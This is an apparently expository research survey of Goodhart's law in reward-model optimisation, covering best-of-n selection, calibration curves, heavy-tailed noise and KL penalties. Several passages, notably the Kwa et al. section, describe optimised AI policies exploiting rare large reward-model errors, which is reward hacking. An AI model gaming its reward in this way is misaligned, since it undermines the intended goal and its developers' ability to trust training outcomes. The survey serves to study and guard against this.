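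*Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) supports the same conclusion with a more abstract result. It measures how much information, in bits, a proxy contains about the true reward. Unless that amount is astronomical, a sufficiently capable agent that maximises the proxy causes a catastrophe. But for any amount above zero, maximising some proxy with that much information improves on the present state of affairs if the agent's capabilities are limited enough. The paper calls this "Goldilocks' Law". It shows that a useful range of optimisation exists under the paper's assumptions, but not where that range ends for a particular proxy.

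### Following a proxy to a boundary

The disk and the recommendation system both involve a boundary on what is possible. *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (Karwowski, Bai and colleagues, 2023) explains geometrically what happens when an optimiser reaches such a boundary.

Suppose someone is walking in a room with a wall 1 metre to the north. The goal is 2 points for every metre north minus 1 for every metre east, but the walker follows a proxy that gives 2 points for every metre north plus 1 for every metre east. Both reward going north. The proxy rises fastest towards the north-north-east, so the walker reaches the wall half a metre east of the start, and the goal has risen from 0 to 1.5. The proxy still rises to the east, so the walker turns and follows the wall. Every metre along it adds 1 to the proxy and takes 1 from the goal. At a corner 3 metres east of the start, the proxy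 is 5 and the goal is −1.

Karwowski and colleagues show that reinforcement learning has this structure when the numbers of states and actions are finite. They describe each policy, or rule for choosing actions, by how often it takes each action in each state, with later steps counting for less. A policy's total reward is a weighted sum of these frequencies, so each reward function corresponds to a direction in the space of frequencies. The achievable frequencies form a polytope, a flat-sided solid, in that space.

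If the proxy and the true reward point less than 90° apart and optimisation starts inside the polytope, following the proxy raises the true reward at first. When the optimiser reaches a face of the polytope, it has to turn and move along the face in a direction that still raises the proxy. If that direction is more than 90° from the true reward, the true reward falls. The optimiser turns again at each new face, and with each turn the proxy gains less per unit of movement, which makes a fall in the true reward more likely as optimisation continues.

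To find out how often this happens, they generated small environments (grids, trees and random networks of states) and pairs of random reward functions. They mixed each pair in different proportions to create proxies at various distances from the true reward. The true reward rose and then fell in 19.3% of the experiments, so a fall is common in such environments but not inevitable. Because the reward functions were random, this figure doesn't estimate how often a fall would occur with proxies that people design.

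The geometry also gives a stopping rule if the largest possible angle θ between the proxy and the true reward is known. Optimisation should stop once the proxy's gain per unit of movement drops below sin θ times its gain in the steepest direction. For the walker, θ is 53° and sin θ is 0.8, but the gain along the wall is 0.45 of the steepest gain, so the rule stops the walk at the wall. In the experiments, the rule prevented every fall in true reward. Runs that used it also lost between 10% and 44% of the reward on average, depending on the size and type of environment, because the rule stops optimisation as soon as any reward function within θ of the proxy could fall.

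### What the gold reward model experiments found

In 2022, Gao and colleagues made the standard measurements of this rise and fall in language models. They used a gold reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of human judges, and trained proxies with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters on its labels. They optimised a GPT-3 model's answers against each proxy, with best-of-n and with reinforcement learning, and scored the results with the gold model. The gold score typically rose at first and later fell, while the proxy score kept rising.

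They fitted a curve to each method. If d is the square root of the KL divergence from the starting model, and R is the gain in gold score, the curves are

best-of-n: R = d(α − βd)

reinforcement learning: R = d(α − β log d)

where α and β are positive numbers estimated separately for each method. The best-of-n curve peaks at d = α/2β and returns to zero at twice that distance, which is four times the KL divergence. For example, if a proxy worked best with 54 samples per answer (3 nats), the formula would predict that the whole gain disappears with about 440,000 samples (12 nats). The curve for reinforcement learning falls more slowly. It can't be right very close to the start, as its slope there is infinite.

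The researchers chose the best-of-n formula after seeing results for up to 1,000 samples per answer, and it predicted the gold scores well when they tested it with up to 60,000. Larger reward models had smaller values of β, so their gold scores fell less. More training data also helped, but reward models trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons were barely better than chance. A larger language model gained less from optimisation but peaked at almost the same KL divergence.

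Independent noise of the kind in the normal model can't cause such a fall. Gao and colleagues expected the main cause to be extremal Goodhart, as answers moved away from those the reward model was trained on. They attributed the β term mostly to extremal Goodhart and part of the α term to regressional Goodhart, but didn't test this by separating the two kinds of error.

Gui and colleagues have since strengthened the argument about noise by proving that, for a goal with bounded values, independent noise can't make best-of-n performance decline if the logarithm of the noise's density is concave, meaning that it never curves upwards. This covers normal noise of any size and also the Laplace distribution, whose tails are somewhat heavier. The proof fails if the noise has very heavy tails or depends on the goal value, so a decline does not by itself prove structural error. Performance also doesn't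 always decline. In public pools of 32 answers per prompt across five sets of tasks, Gui and colleagues found few failures at the top of the ranking, all in code generation. Pools of that size can't show what would happen with thousands of answers.

Gao and colleagues could not find an equally clean rule for how the curves depend on the amount of training data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, studied this with a gold model of 70 billion parameters and proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion, trained on between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. They recorded the best gold score each proxy reached with up to 8,192 samples per answer. This peak grew roughly in proportion to √(log M), where M is the number of comparisons. Going from 1,000 comparisons to 100,000 raises √(log M) by only 29%. The data clearly ruled out growth in proportion to M or √M, but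 for the smallest proxy, log M fitted about equally well.

They also tested random error in the labels, which Gao and colleagues had left out. They drew each label at random, with the better answer more likely to win, which changed a third of the labels. The peak still followed nearly the same pattern, though less tightly.

Their theory explains why the gain grows so slowly. M comparisons involve at most 2M answers, and they reveal nothing about any others if the answers' values are independent. If these values are normal with standard deviation σ, and a share p of all answers is relevant to a given prompt, the expected gain from any method is at most

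σ√(2·min{K, log(1 + 2pM)})

where K is the permitted KL divergence. Beyond about log(pM) nats, further optimisation has no new information to use. Aouad and colleagues therefore recommend increasing the KL limit only with the logarithm of the amount of data.

This limit explains why gains stop, but not why the gold score falls. The proxy in their proof equals the expected goal value given the data, so optimising it harder can't reduce the expected goal value. The gold score can fall only if the proxy rates some answers higher than the data justify, as a reward model does if its score keeps rising with length.

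Evidence about newer kinds of judges is more limited. *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* (2026) found that larger judges and larger policies were both associated with better gold ratings, but it fitted six coefficients to only 16 configurations and does not claim a universal law. It also does not rely on its fits to KL divergence, because the origin of some KL values is uncertain, so it neither confirms nor refutes the 2022 curves.

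## The point at which the two proxies change places

We can find where a noisy proxy overtakes a biased one from their calibration curves alone. A proxy's calibration curve gives the average goal value at each quantile u of its score.

### From a calibration curve to a result

Under best-of-n, the winner's expected goal value is the average of the curve Q(u), weighted by the density of the winner's quantile:

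V(n) = ∫ Q(u)·n·uⁿ⁻¹ du, taken from 0 to 1

Khalaf, Verdun and colleagues used this density to work out when a larger n starts to do harm (*Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, 2025), and Gui and colleagues built on their work. The formula assumes independent draws and no ties. Only the order of the scores matters, so doubling every score would not change which answer is chosen. For a language model that answers many prompts, we can rank the answers within each prompt, average the curves over the prompts and use the same formula.

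With one candidate, every part of the curve has equal weight, so V(1) is the pool average for any proxy. With two candidates, the upper half of the curve has 75% of the weight. With 10, the top tenth has 65%, and with 100, the top hundredth has 63%. As n grows, the result therefore goes from depending on the whole curve to depending mostly on roughly the top 1/n of it.

The case n = 2 is especially simple. V(2) is twice the average of goal value times quantile, and the average quantile is 1/2, so

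V(2) − V(1) = 2 × (covariance of goal value and score quantile)

With two candidates, the proxy whose ranking has the higher covariance with the goal always gives the better result, regardless of the rest of the curve's shape.

### A worked example

The numbers in this example are illustrative. Suppose the essays' worth is spread evenly between −0.5 and 0.5. A random pick is then worth 0 on average, and a perfect proxy would have the curve Q(u) = u − 1/2.

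The noisy examiner puts 60% of the essays exactly where they belong in the ranking and the other 40% in random places. His calibration curve is a straight line with 60% of the perfect slope:

Q(u) = 0.6(u − 1/2)

The biased examiner ranks most essays almost perfectly, but she greatly overrates a few poor ones, which end up at the top. Her curve is

Q(u) = (u − 1/2) − 0.8(u⁹⁹ − 0.01)

The term u⁹⁹ is close to zero for most of the pool, but reaches 0.37 at u = 0.99 and 1 at u = 1. Subtracting its average, 0.01, keeps the curve's average at zero. Her curve rises to 0.455 at u = 0.956, then falls to 0.20 at u = 0.99 and −0.29 at u = 1. About two thirds of the fall happens within the top 1%.

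The average of uᵏ for the winner of n candidates is n/(n + k), so the expected values are

noisy: 0.3(n − 1)/(n + 1)

biased: (n − 1)/(2(n + 1)) − 0.8(n/(n + 99) − 0.01)

| n | Noisy proxy | Biased proxy | Chance that the winner is from the top 1% of scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.100 | 0.159 | 2% |
| 5 | 0.200 | 0.303 | 5% |
| 11 | 0.250 | 0.345 | 10% |
| 32 | 0.2818 | 0.2823 | 28% |
| 33 | 0.282 | 0.279 | 28% |
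| 100 | 0.294 | 0.096 | 63% |
| 1,000 | 0.299 | −0.221 | over 99.9% |

The biased proxy gives its best result at n = 11 and loses its lead over the noisy proxy at n = 33. From n = 167 onward, it does worse than a random pick. As n grows without limit, its result approaches −0.292, the true value at the point where the biased proxy's score is highest, while the noisy proxy's result approaches 0.3.

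The noisy examiner starts to pick better essays than the biased one well before n = 100, even though the biased examiner's defect is worst in the top 1% of scores. At n = 33, the winner comes from that top 1% only about a quarter of the time, but the biased examiner's winners are then so much worse than the noisy examiner's that they cancel her advantage in the rest of the range.

### What weak selection can predict

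The biased examiner's lead grows with each essay added to the pile, from 0.059 with 2 essays to 0.105 with 7. Extending that trend would give the wrong answer for a pile of 50.

Choi, Nam and Lee (2026), in *Predicting Human-Gain Curves under Local Proxy Optimization from Repeated Ratings*, show how much a tester can learn from gentle optimisation. They take a fixed set of items and give each one a weight proportional to e^(t × score), so that raising t gradually shifts weight towards high scorers. If d is the KL divergence from the original weights, the gain in human-rated quality for small d is approximately

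A√d + Bd

The coefficient A is √2 times the covariance of goal and proxy, divided by the proxy's standard deviation. As with two candidates, the first effect of selection depends only on how well proxy and goal vary together. The second coefficient, B, depends on how good the items are whose scores lie far from the average, with a correction for lopsided score distributions. Two proxies can have the same correlation with the goal, and hence the same A, but different values of B.

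Choi and colleagues estimated A and B from 30% of the items in sets of human-rated texts, including summaries and translations, and predicted the gains on the other 70%. Using both terms gave smaller errors than using A alone. The predictions went up to a divergence of 0.1 nats, which is very weak optimisation, since the standard formula gives 0.19 nats for choosing the better of two candidates.

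Two such approximations are equal when √d = (A₁ − A₂)/(B₂ − B₁), which gives an estimate of where the proxies change places. For the two examiners, with each essay's quantile as its score, the estimate is about 91 nats, but the real crossing is at about 2.5 nats, both for best-of-n and for the gradual reweighting. The estimate fails because A and B, like a correlation, are averages over the whole pool. Choi and colleagues warn against using their formula this way. They describe it as local, and say that a negative B indicates that gains are starting to level off, not that they will later turn into losses.

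### What moves the crossing point

The example has three adjustable numbers. Let a be the slope of the noisy curve, which was 0.6. Let the biased curve be (u − 1/2) − c(uᵖ − 1/(p + 1)), so that c is the depth of the defect and p its rarity, which were 0.8 and 99. The defect is then concentrated in roughly the top 1/p of scores. Both results contain the factor n − 1, which cancels when we set them equal, and the crossing point is

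n* = (sp − g)/(g − s), where s = 1 − a and g = 2cp/(p + 1)

With the original numbers, n* is 32.1, so the noisy proxy does better from n = 33 onwards. The next table changes one number at a time.

| Essays the noisy examiner places correctly | Depth of the biased examiner's defect | Where the defect lies | Noisy proxy leads from |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 0.8 | top 1% | n = 33 |
| 80% | 0.8 | top 1% | n = 14 |
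| 96% | 0.8 | top 1% | n = 2 |
| 60% | 0.8 | top 0.1% | n = 333 |
| 60% | 0.8 | top 0.01% | n = 3,333 |
| 60% | 0.4 | top 1% | n = 100 |
| 60% | 0.2 | top 1% | never |

Making the defect ten times rarer moves the crossing point to an n about ten times larger, but the reversal still happens because the defect always turns up once n is large enough. Reducing the noise moves the crossing point to a smaller n. If the noisy examiner places more than about 95% of the essays correctly, he is ahead from n = 2 and there is no reversal.

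The last row shows that a proxy's result can fall under strong selection and still stay ahead of the other's. With a depth of 0.2, the biased examiner's result peaks at 0.423 with 27 essays and then declines towards 0.302, but the noisy examiner's never exceeds 0.3. The two change places only if the biased examiner's result declines towards a value below the noisy examiner's upper limit.

### How often two proxies can change places

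In the example, the two proxies change places once. In general they could change places more often, but the shapes of the curves limit how many times. This limit follows from a theorem Gui and colleagues proved about a single proxy.

They begin with the value of one more candidate. A new candidate makes a difference only if it beats the best of the n already drawn. The winner's quantile then jumps upwards, and the result changes by however much the curve rises or falls over the jump. For the jump to pass a given quantile u, the old winner must be below u, which has probability uⁿ, and the newcomer above it, which has probability 1 − u. For a smooth curve with slope Q′(u), this gives

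V(n + 1) − V(n) = ∫ uⁿ(1 − u)·Q′(u) du, taken from 0 to 1

The weight uⁿ(1 − u) is largest at u = n/(n + 1), which approaches 1 as n grows. The value of adding another candidate therefore depends more and more on the slope of the curve near u = 1.

By the theorem, V(n), the result of best-of-n, has no more turning points than the calibration curve Q(u). If Q(u) never falls, V(n) never falls either. If Q(u) rises to a single peak and then falls, V(n) does the same or has no interior peak. In the single-peaked case, once an extra candidate fails to help, no further candidate will help.

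An experiment by Gui and colleagues shows such a bend. A language model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, generated 256 answers to each of 500 mathematics problems, and a reward model from the Tulu 3 project scored them. When the reward model was given each question with its answer, accuracy was highest at n = 64, and the small decline after that was within the margin of error. When it was given only the answers, accuracy peaked at n = 4 and was 6 percentage points lower at n = 256. The answers were the same in both cases, so only the calibration curve could have changed. Answers in the top 1% of scores were correct 5.4 points more often than average when the question was included, but 3.1 points less often than average when it was left out. The missing question was probably not the whole cause, because accuracy did not clearly fall when the researchers replaced the question with a placeholder and kept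 the usual chat format.

Khalaf and colleagues make the stronger claim that V(n) has at most one turning point for any goal with bounded values. But in the earlier example of a regime change at a score of 3, V(n) rises, falls and then rises again. Capping the goal at 10 and −10 would make it bounded without visibly changing that pattern. The proof mistakenly applies a theorem about a fixed function to one that changes with n. The claim does hold when the calibration curve has a single peak.

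We can compare two proxies by applying the same method to the gap between their curves. Suppose the curves cross once, at quantile c, and proxy A is lower than proxy B below c and higher above it. A's result minus B's is the integral of the gap times n·uⁿ⁻¹. Dividing by n·cⁿ⁻¹ leaves the sign unchanged and gives the integral of the gap times (u/c)ⁿ⁻¹. At n = 1 this is zero, because both proxies then give the pool average. As n grows, (u/c)ⁿ⁻¹ shrinks below c, where A is lower, and grows above c, where A is higher. The integral is therefore positive for every n from 2 upwards, so A gives the higher result.

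For curves that cross more than once, let c be the last crossing. Differentiating the integral with respect to n multiplies the gap by ln(u/c), which is negative below c and positive above it. The product therefore has the same sign just below c as just above it, and changes sign one time fewer than the gap. A smooth function has at most one more zero than its derivative. Repeating the step until no sign changes are left shows that if the gap changes sign k times, the difference between the results is zero for at most k values of n. One of these is always n = 1, so two proxies can change places at most k − 1 times beyond n = 1.

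The gap between two different curves must change sign at least once, because both curves have the same average. The proxies can change places only if the gap changes sign at least twice. If two proxies are each jointly normal with the goal and both correlations are positive, their curves cross only at the median, which also shows why the proxies never change places.

The two examiners' curves cross at u = 0.48 and u = 0.986. The biased examiner's curve is lower in the bottom 48% of her ranking, which counts in her favour because the worst essays belong there. It is higher from there to the top 1.4%, where it is lower again. Because the difference between the curves changes sign twice, the proxies can change places at most once as n grows. To find out whether they do, we need only compare the covariances, which decide the order at n = 2, and the tops of the curves, which decide it for very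 large n. If the same proxy is ahead on both, it leads throughout. Otherwise, the proxies change places exactly once.

With three changes of sign, a second reversal can occur. An example is the pair made up of the proxy with the regime change at 3 and a very noisy proxy whose correlation with the goal is 0.15. The noisy proxy's winner is worth about 0.4 at n = 100, 0.5 at n = 1,000 and 0.7 at n = 1,000,000. The other proxy's winner is worth 2.0, 0.3 and 0.9, so that proxy leads at first, falls behind, and then leads again. For this pair, the claim that the noisy proxy is better under strong selection would be true only over a limited range.

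### The same reversal between two generators

The integral also applies to one scorer with two sources of candidates. *Do Visual RL Gains Scale at Test Time?* (Wang and Ying, 2026) compared image generators before and after reinforcement learning. For each generator, it used a curve of the score at each quantile of that generator's images. These curves can't fall as the quantile rises, so more samples never make either generator's results worse, but the two curves can cross.

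One experiment tested Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium on 800 difficult prompts, each for a particular combination of objects. It drew 128 images per prompt and selected among them by the evaluation score itself, so there was no gap between proxy and goal. Five versions of the model trained with standard methods all scored higher than the original with one image per prompt, and all scored lower with 128. The original overtook them at different points between 4 and 64 images. One version scored 0.235 against the original's 0.180 with one image, 0.507 against 0.498 with 16, and 0.566 against 0.568 with 32. Training had improved the typical image but made the rare excellent ones less good or less frequent.

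One crossing of their curves is enough for a reversal between two generators, whereas two proxies on a shared pool need two crossings. This is because the proxies must have the same average score at n = 1, which accounts for one change of sign, while the generators' average scores can differ.

The reversal didn't appear in every task. When the prompts asked for written text in the image, the trained models' lead shrank without disappearing, and on a measure of human preference it stayed about the same. Wang and Ying also trained a version to do well at several sample sizes at once. It stayed ahead of the original up to 128 images, where it scored 0.700 against 0.685, but its score with one image, 0.229, was slightly below that of the best standard versions.

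### When the strength is a free choice

All these comparisons use the same n for both proxies. At n = 1,000, the noisy examiner's choice is worth 0.52 more than the biased examiner's. But a committee with 1,000 essays can draw 11 at random and let the biased examiner choose from those, for an expected worth of 0.345. The expected worth of the noisy examiner's choice never exceeds 0.3, however many essays he marks. If the committee can choose n, it should hire the biased examiner, even though she does worse than him at every n from 33 upwards.

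When the strength of optimisation can be chosen freely, the proxies should be compared by the best result each can reach with the candidates available. If the noisy examiner places 80% of the essays correctly, his result passes the biased examiner's best, 0.345, at n = 14 and approaches 0.4, so he is the better choice with 14 or more essays. If he places 70% correctly, he overtakes her from n = 22 when both judge the same number of essays, but he needs 131 essays to beat what she achieves with 11. At that level of noise, the biased proxy is almost as good, and far cheaper if each candidate costs money to produce.

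The committee needs to know roughly where to stop. In the original example it has some room for error, because the biased examiner's result is above 0.3 for every n from 5 to 27. A mistake about where the defect lies can do much more harm. If the defect were spread over about the top 10% of scores instead of the top 1%, the biased examiner's choice from 11 essays would be worth only 0.06, compared with the noisy examiner's 0.25.

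Khalaf and colleagues propose a method, HedgeTune, for finding the stopping point from a sample of candidates whose goal values are known. It looks for the n at which

∫ Q(u)·(1 + n·ln u)·uⁿ⁻¹ du = 0, taken from 0 to 1

The left side is the rate at which the expected result changes with n. For the biased examiner the solution is 11.4, which rounds to 11. The search assumes that the result has only one peak.

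A test of the method used 800 prompts with 12,600 answers each. One reward model served as the gold standard, and smaller models trained on its preferences served as proxies. In runs where the gold score rose and then fell, the method found a sample size near the peak. In runs where the proxy conflicted with the gold score from the start, the best choice was not to optimise at all.

The stopping point also depends on which model produced the candidates. Gui and colleagues looked at how one reward model, Eurus-RM-7B, ranked programs by different language models, with 32 attempts at each coding task. The four highest-scoring attempts were correct 13 percentage points more often than the average attempt for Llama 3 8B, but about 13 points less often for Claude 3 Haiku. Raising n from its best value to 32 lowered accuracy by only 1 point for Llama 3 8B but by 18 points for Claude 3 Haiku. A stopping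 point found with one model's output could therefore be badly wrong for another's. Even with a single model, accuracy can peak at different values of n for easy and hard prompts, in which case no single value is best for all of them.

If the KL limit grows with the logarithm of the number of comparisons, as Aouad and colleagues recommend, a reward model trained on 100,000 comparisons can be optimised about 4.6 nats further than one trained on 1,000. Testing both at the same strength could mean stopping the first too early or pushing the second too far, so each should have its own limit.

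A single number can't fully describe the strength of optimisation, because the method of selection also matters. Suppose the committee has a very large pile and picks at random from the top eighth of the biased examiner's ranking. The expected worth is 0.38, which is higher than best-of-n gives with her ranking at any n, because most of the top eighth lies below the defect. Khalaf and colleagues studied another softer method, which draws n candidates and chooses one at random, with probabilities that rise with the score. In a test where they made the proxy disagree with the goal in the top 5% of scores, the tuned method gave a result about 10% higher than best-of-n from around 50 samples onwards.

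Sometimes the committee cannot limit the strength of the optimisation. If the biased examiner's marks come from a program that pupils can run at home, a pupil might write 1,000 drafts and submit only the highest-scoring one. The committee may then receive only a few essays, but each has already been selected from many drafts. Drawing 11 of them at random would not undo that selection, so the relevant comparison is at n = 1,000 or above, where the noisy examiner is better.

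## When random error is the more dangerous kind

In the comparisons so far, the noisy examiner's choices never got worse as the pile grew. They can get worse if a few of his errors are enormous, or if he is least consistent about the worst essays. A biased examiner may then be safer for a large pile.

### When a very high score is probably a mistake

Suppose half the essays are good, worth 1, and half are poor, worth 0. An examiner's mark is the essay's worth plus a random error with variance 3. An essay that scores 10 is either good with an error of 9 or poor with an error of 10. The chance that it is good therefore depends on how much rarer an error of 10 is than an error of 9.

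If the errors are normal, an error of 10 is about 24 times rarer than an error of 9, so an essay that scores 10 has a 96% probability of being good. But some distributions have heavy tails, meaning that the probability of a large error falls more slowly than any exponential curve. Student's t distribution, for example, looks like a bell curve, but its tails get heavier as its "degrees of freedom" decrease. With three degrees of freedom and the same variance as the normal distribution, an error of 10 is only 1.5 times rarer than an error of 9, so the probability that the essay is good drops to 60%.

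The Laplace distribution lies between the two. Its tails are exactly exponential, so errors become rarer by the same factor with each extra unit of size. The table gives the probability that an essay with a given score is good.

| Score | Normal errors | Laplace errors | Student's t errors, three degrees of freedom |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 62% | 69% | 75% |
| 5 | 82% | 69% | 68% |
| 10 | 96% | 69% | 60% |
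| 100 | over 99.9% | 69% | 51% |

With the heavy-tailed errors, a score of 2 is better evidence of a good essay than a score of 100. Gui and colleagues calculated that best-of-n works best in this case with 11 candidates. The winner is then good about 73% of the time. That rate falls to 66% with 100 candidates, 58% with 1,000 and 54% with 10,000. Normal errors with the same variance would give about 72% with 11 candidates and 87% with 1,000.

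A biased examiner, by comparison, gives the top mark to every good essay and to the three fifths of poor essays that are on her favourite topic. The committee picks a winner at random from the essays with top marks. That winner is good 60% of the time with two essays and 62.5% of the time with a large pile. With the heavy-tailed examiner, the winner is good 61% of the time with two essays, 73% with 11 and 58% with 1,000. The heavy-tailed examiner is therefore the better choice for a small pile and the biased one for a large pile, the opposite of the original story.

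She does better in the large pile because her errors have a limit. If an examiner adds between 0 and 3 marks to each essay's true mark, the essay she ranks first is at most 3 marks worse than the best one, however large the pile. There is no such guarantee with heavy-tailed noise.

### Where each kind of noise leads

Gui and colleagues proved a general version of this result for goals with bounded values and noise that is independent of the goal. As n grows without limit, the winner's expected goal value approaches one of three levels:

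- With normal noise, it approaches the highest possible goal value.
- With Laplace noise, it levels off somewhere between the pool average and the highest value.
- With heavier tails, such as those of Student's t, it returns to the pool average.

If a candidate has one more unit of goal value, it needs one unit less error to reach the same score. With normal noise, this difference in error favours better candidates more strongly as scores rise, until only the best are plausible winners. With Laplace noise, the difference has the same effect at every score. With heavier tails, it hardly matters at extreme scores, which then contain almost no information about the goal.

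Even if an examiner's errors are normal except for an occasional heavy-tailed one, nearly all the most extreme scores come from the heavy-tailed errors. The expected goal value therefore still eventually returns to the average as the number of candidates grows. Halving the frequency of these errors only raises the number of candidates at which they start to matter by a factor of about two.

Gui and colleagues tested the theory in 162 simulated settings, combining three distributions of goal values, nine kinds of error and six levels of correlation between proxy and goal. They drew 20,000 sets of 512 candidates for each setting. In 54 of the settings, the goal values were spread evenly over a fixed range, as the theorem allows. Among these, performance clearly peaked and then fell in all 24 settings with Student's t errors of six or fewer degrees of freedom, and in no others. It never fell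 with normal errors. With Student's t errors of 30 degrees of freedom, it was still rising at 512 candidates, although the theorem implies that it must eventually fall.

A more accurate proxy delayed and reduced the fall but didn't prevent it. With 2.5 degrees of freedom, raising the correlation from 0.5 to 0.95 moved the peak from n = 12 to n = 32. The fall between the peak and n = 512 shrank from 0.50 to 0.30 standard deviations of the goal.

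El-Mhamdi and Hoang distinguish a weak Goodhart's law, under which over-optimising the proxy is useless for the goal, from a strong one, under which it is harmful. A return to the pool average is an example of the weak form, because the committee loses everything it gained by selecting but ends up no worse off than if it had picked an essay at random.

### Why a KL penalty may not help

Developers who train a language model against a reward model usually subtract a penalty for KL divergence from the starting model, to keep the trained model close to texts that the reward model scores reliably. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) proved in *Catastrophic Goodhart* that this penalty does not protect against heavy-tailed errors. However small the permitted divergence, policies within it can reach arbitrarily high average scores.

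Such a policy produces answers with enormous errors, but very rarely. Suppose an error exceeds t with probability 1/t³. The starting model then produces an error above 1,000 once in a billion answers. A policy that does so in 1% of its answers, and otherwise behaves like the starting model, raises the average score by more than 10. Its KL divergence from the starting model is only 0.15 nats. If it instead produces errors above a million in one of every 100,000 answers, the average score still rises by more than 10, and the divergence falls to 0.0003 nats. With normal errors of standard deviation 1, producing errors above 1,000 in 1% of answers would require a divergence of about 5,000 nats.

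Kwa and colleagues show that if goal values have light (that is, not heavy) tails under the starting model, any gain in the average goal value must shrink to zero as the divergence from that model does. If the proxy score has heavy tails under the same model, the score can grow without limit while the average goal value approaches a level no higher than the starting model's. These two conditions are enough, so the error doesn't have to be independent of the goal.

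They also studied keeping only the options that score above a cut-off t. If error and goal are independent and the error's tail is sufficiently heavier than the goal's, the average goal value of the options kept returns to the pool average as t rises. The comparison between the tails matters because a very high score is good evidence of a high goal value when extreme goal values are more common than extreme errors.

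The results are more encouraging for light-tailed errors. The best policy under a KL penalty multiplies each answer's starting probability by a factor proportional to exp(U/β), where U is the score and β is the weight on the penalty. If goal and error are independent, this factor splits into one part for the goal and one for the error. Reducing β therefore always shifts the answers towards higher goal values, and if those values have no upper limit, their average can grow without limit. Kwa and colleagues state this result for light tails in general, but it holds only if the tails fall faster than exponentially. With Laplace errors, the penalised score has no maximum once β is small enough, so no best policy exists.

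The theorem about heavy tails shows that bad policies exist, but not that training will find them. Kwa and colleagues think it more likely that, under an ordinary penalty, both the score and the divergence would keep growing, and progress towards the goal might grow too. They are more pessimistic about training that holds the divergence at a fixed limit. They expect that once the score is very high, a system will gain more by making its rare errors larger than by improving its ordinary answers.

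Tests of two open reward models, Starling 7B-alpha and a small model based on Pythia 1.4B, suggest that their scores have light tails. Starling's scores for 16,000 texts written by Llama 7B-chat roughly followed a normal distribution. A search method was also used to find inputs with unusually high scores. Producing the best of these 1% of the time would raise the average score by only about 0.03 and would require a KL divergence of 13 nats. Light-tailed scores suggest light-tailed errors but don't prove them, and the search covered only a tiny part of the possible texts.

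A cap on the score would remove the problem of unlimited rewards, and it can also help with best-of-n. In the example with Student's t errors, suppose the committee treats every score above 2 as a 2 and draws lots among the ties. About 74% of the essays that score above 2 are good, so the winner from a very large pile is good about 74% of the time instead of about half. A cap causes trouble when extreme values are real, as in Kwa and colleagues' example of a system that trades stocks. Financial returns have heavy tails, and a system with a capped reward would have no reason to take huge gains or losses into account.

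If reward models have light-tailed errors that are independent of the goal, those errors should do no harm, yet the gold scores in Gao and colleagues' experiments fell. Kwa and colleagues think this is probably because the errors depend on the goal, so that answers with large errors tend to be bad ones. They also allow that OpenAI's reward models may have had heavier-tailed errors than the open models.

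### When large errors go with poor options

Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, dropped the assumption that the goal and the error are independent and worked through two cases. In one, the goal and the error are jointly normal, and the goal varies more than the error. As the cut-off on the proxy score rises, the average goal value of the options above it then keeps rising, whatever the correlation between goal and error. Among these options, the correlation between proxy and goal shrinks towards zero, because they all have nearly the same proxy score. Majka and El-Mhamdi call this "benign", since someone who tracked only the correlation would think the proxy had failed when the goal was still improving.

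In the other case, goal values follow an exponential distribution with an average of 1. The error has a heavy tail and tends to be larger for options with lower goal values. Raising the cut-off lowers the average goal value towards zero, the worst value possible. This is the strong form of Goodhart's law, and the loss is greater than independent noise could cause.

In this model, average goal value falls faster when the error has a lighter tail, because an error of a given size can then come only from an even worse option. Suppose no error is smaller than 1. If the probability of an error above t is 1/t², the average goal value of options that score above 100 is about 0.0001. If the probability is 1/t³, the average is about 0.000001. With independent errors, heavier tails do more damage.

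Maier, Maier and David (2025), in *Take Goodhart Seriously*, cite mathematical results of this kind to support limiting how far developers optimise general-purpose AI systems. They argue that the strong form of Goodhart's law is plausibly the default under strong optimisation, because the conditions for a better outcome are narrow, and that nobody can locate the breaking point in advance. The theorems show that proxies can fail in this way, but not that they do so by default. Majka and El-Mhamdi's harmful case depends on a specific link between large errors and low goal values, and in their jointly normal case the goal keeps improving.

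### Noise that is largest for the worst options

Normally distributed errors can also do harm if their spread differs between options. Suppose an examiner marks good essays fairly consistently but cannot follow poor ones, so his marks for those vary more. His errors still average zero for both kinds of essay, and only an essay's quality affects them, so he is unbiased even in the strict sense.

As before, half the essays are worth 1 and half are worth 0. The standard deviation of his error is 1 for good essays and 2 for poor ones. An essay that scores 1 has a 69% chance of being good. That chance falls to 45% at a score of 3 and to under 2% at a score of 5. It falls so far because a good essay needs an error of four standard deviations to score 5, while a poor one needs only two and a half.

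Choosing the top scorer then favours essays with variable marks, which are the poor ones. It picks a good essay 59% of the time from 3 essays, 47% from 10 and 11% from 100. With 10 essays, the committee would do better to choose at random than to use this examiner's marks.

Gui and colleagues proved that, as n grows, the goal value of the best-of-n pick approaches the value at which normal noise has the largest spread, provided there is only one such value. If that value is below the pool average, strong selection is worse than a random pick. Even a small difference in spread eventually matters more than a large difference in goal value, because the advantage of a wider spread grows with the square of the score, while that of a higher goal value grows only in proportion to the score.

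They simulated this with goal values between −1.73 and 1.73, which average zero. The spread of the errors fell as the goal value rose, and was about seven times larger for the worst options than for the best. Performance fell after an early peak in four of the six settings. At a correlation of 0.5 between proxy and goal, it peaked at n = 4 and had fallen by 1.94 at n = 512. The peak could not have been higher than 1.73, so performance at n = 512 must have been below zero, the average for a random pick.

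At a correlation of 0.8, the proxy ranked two options correctly 83% of the time, yet performance still fell by 0.60 after peaking at 32 candidates. At correlations of 0.9 and 0.95, performance did not clearly fall, at least up to 512 candidates. When the researchers reversed the pattern, so that the best options had the most variable scores, performance was highest at 512 candidates in all six settings.

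An error that grows in proportion to the size of the goal value can have the same effect. If the worst option is further from zero than the best one, its score varies the most, and best-of-n selects it once n is large enough. If the two are equally far from zero, their errors have the same spread, and best-of-n favours the best option because its goal value is higher.

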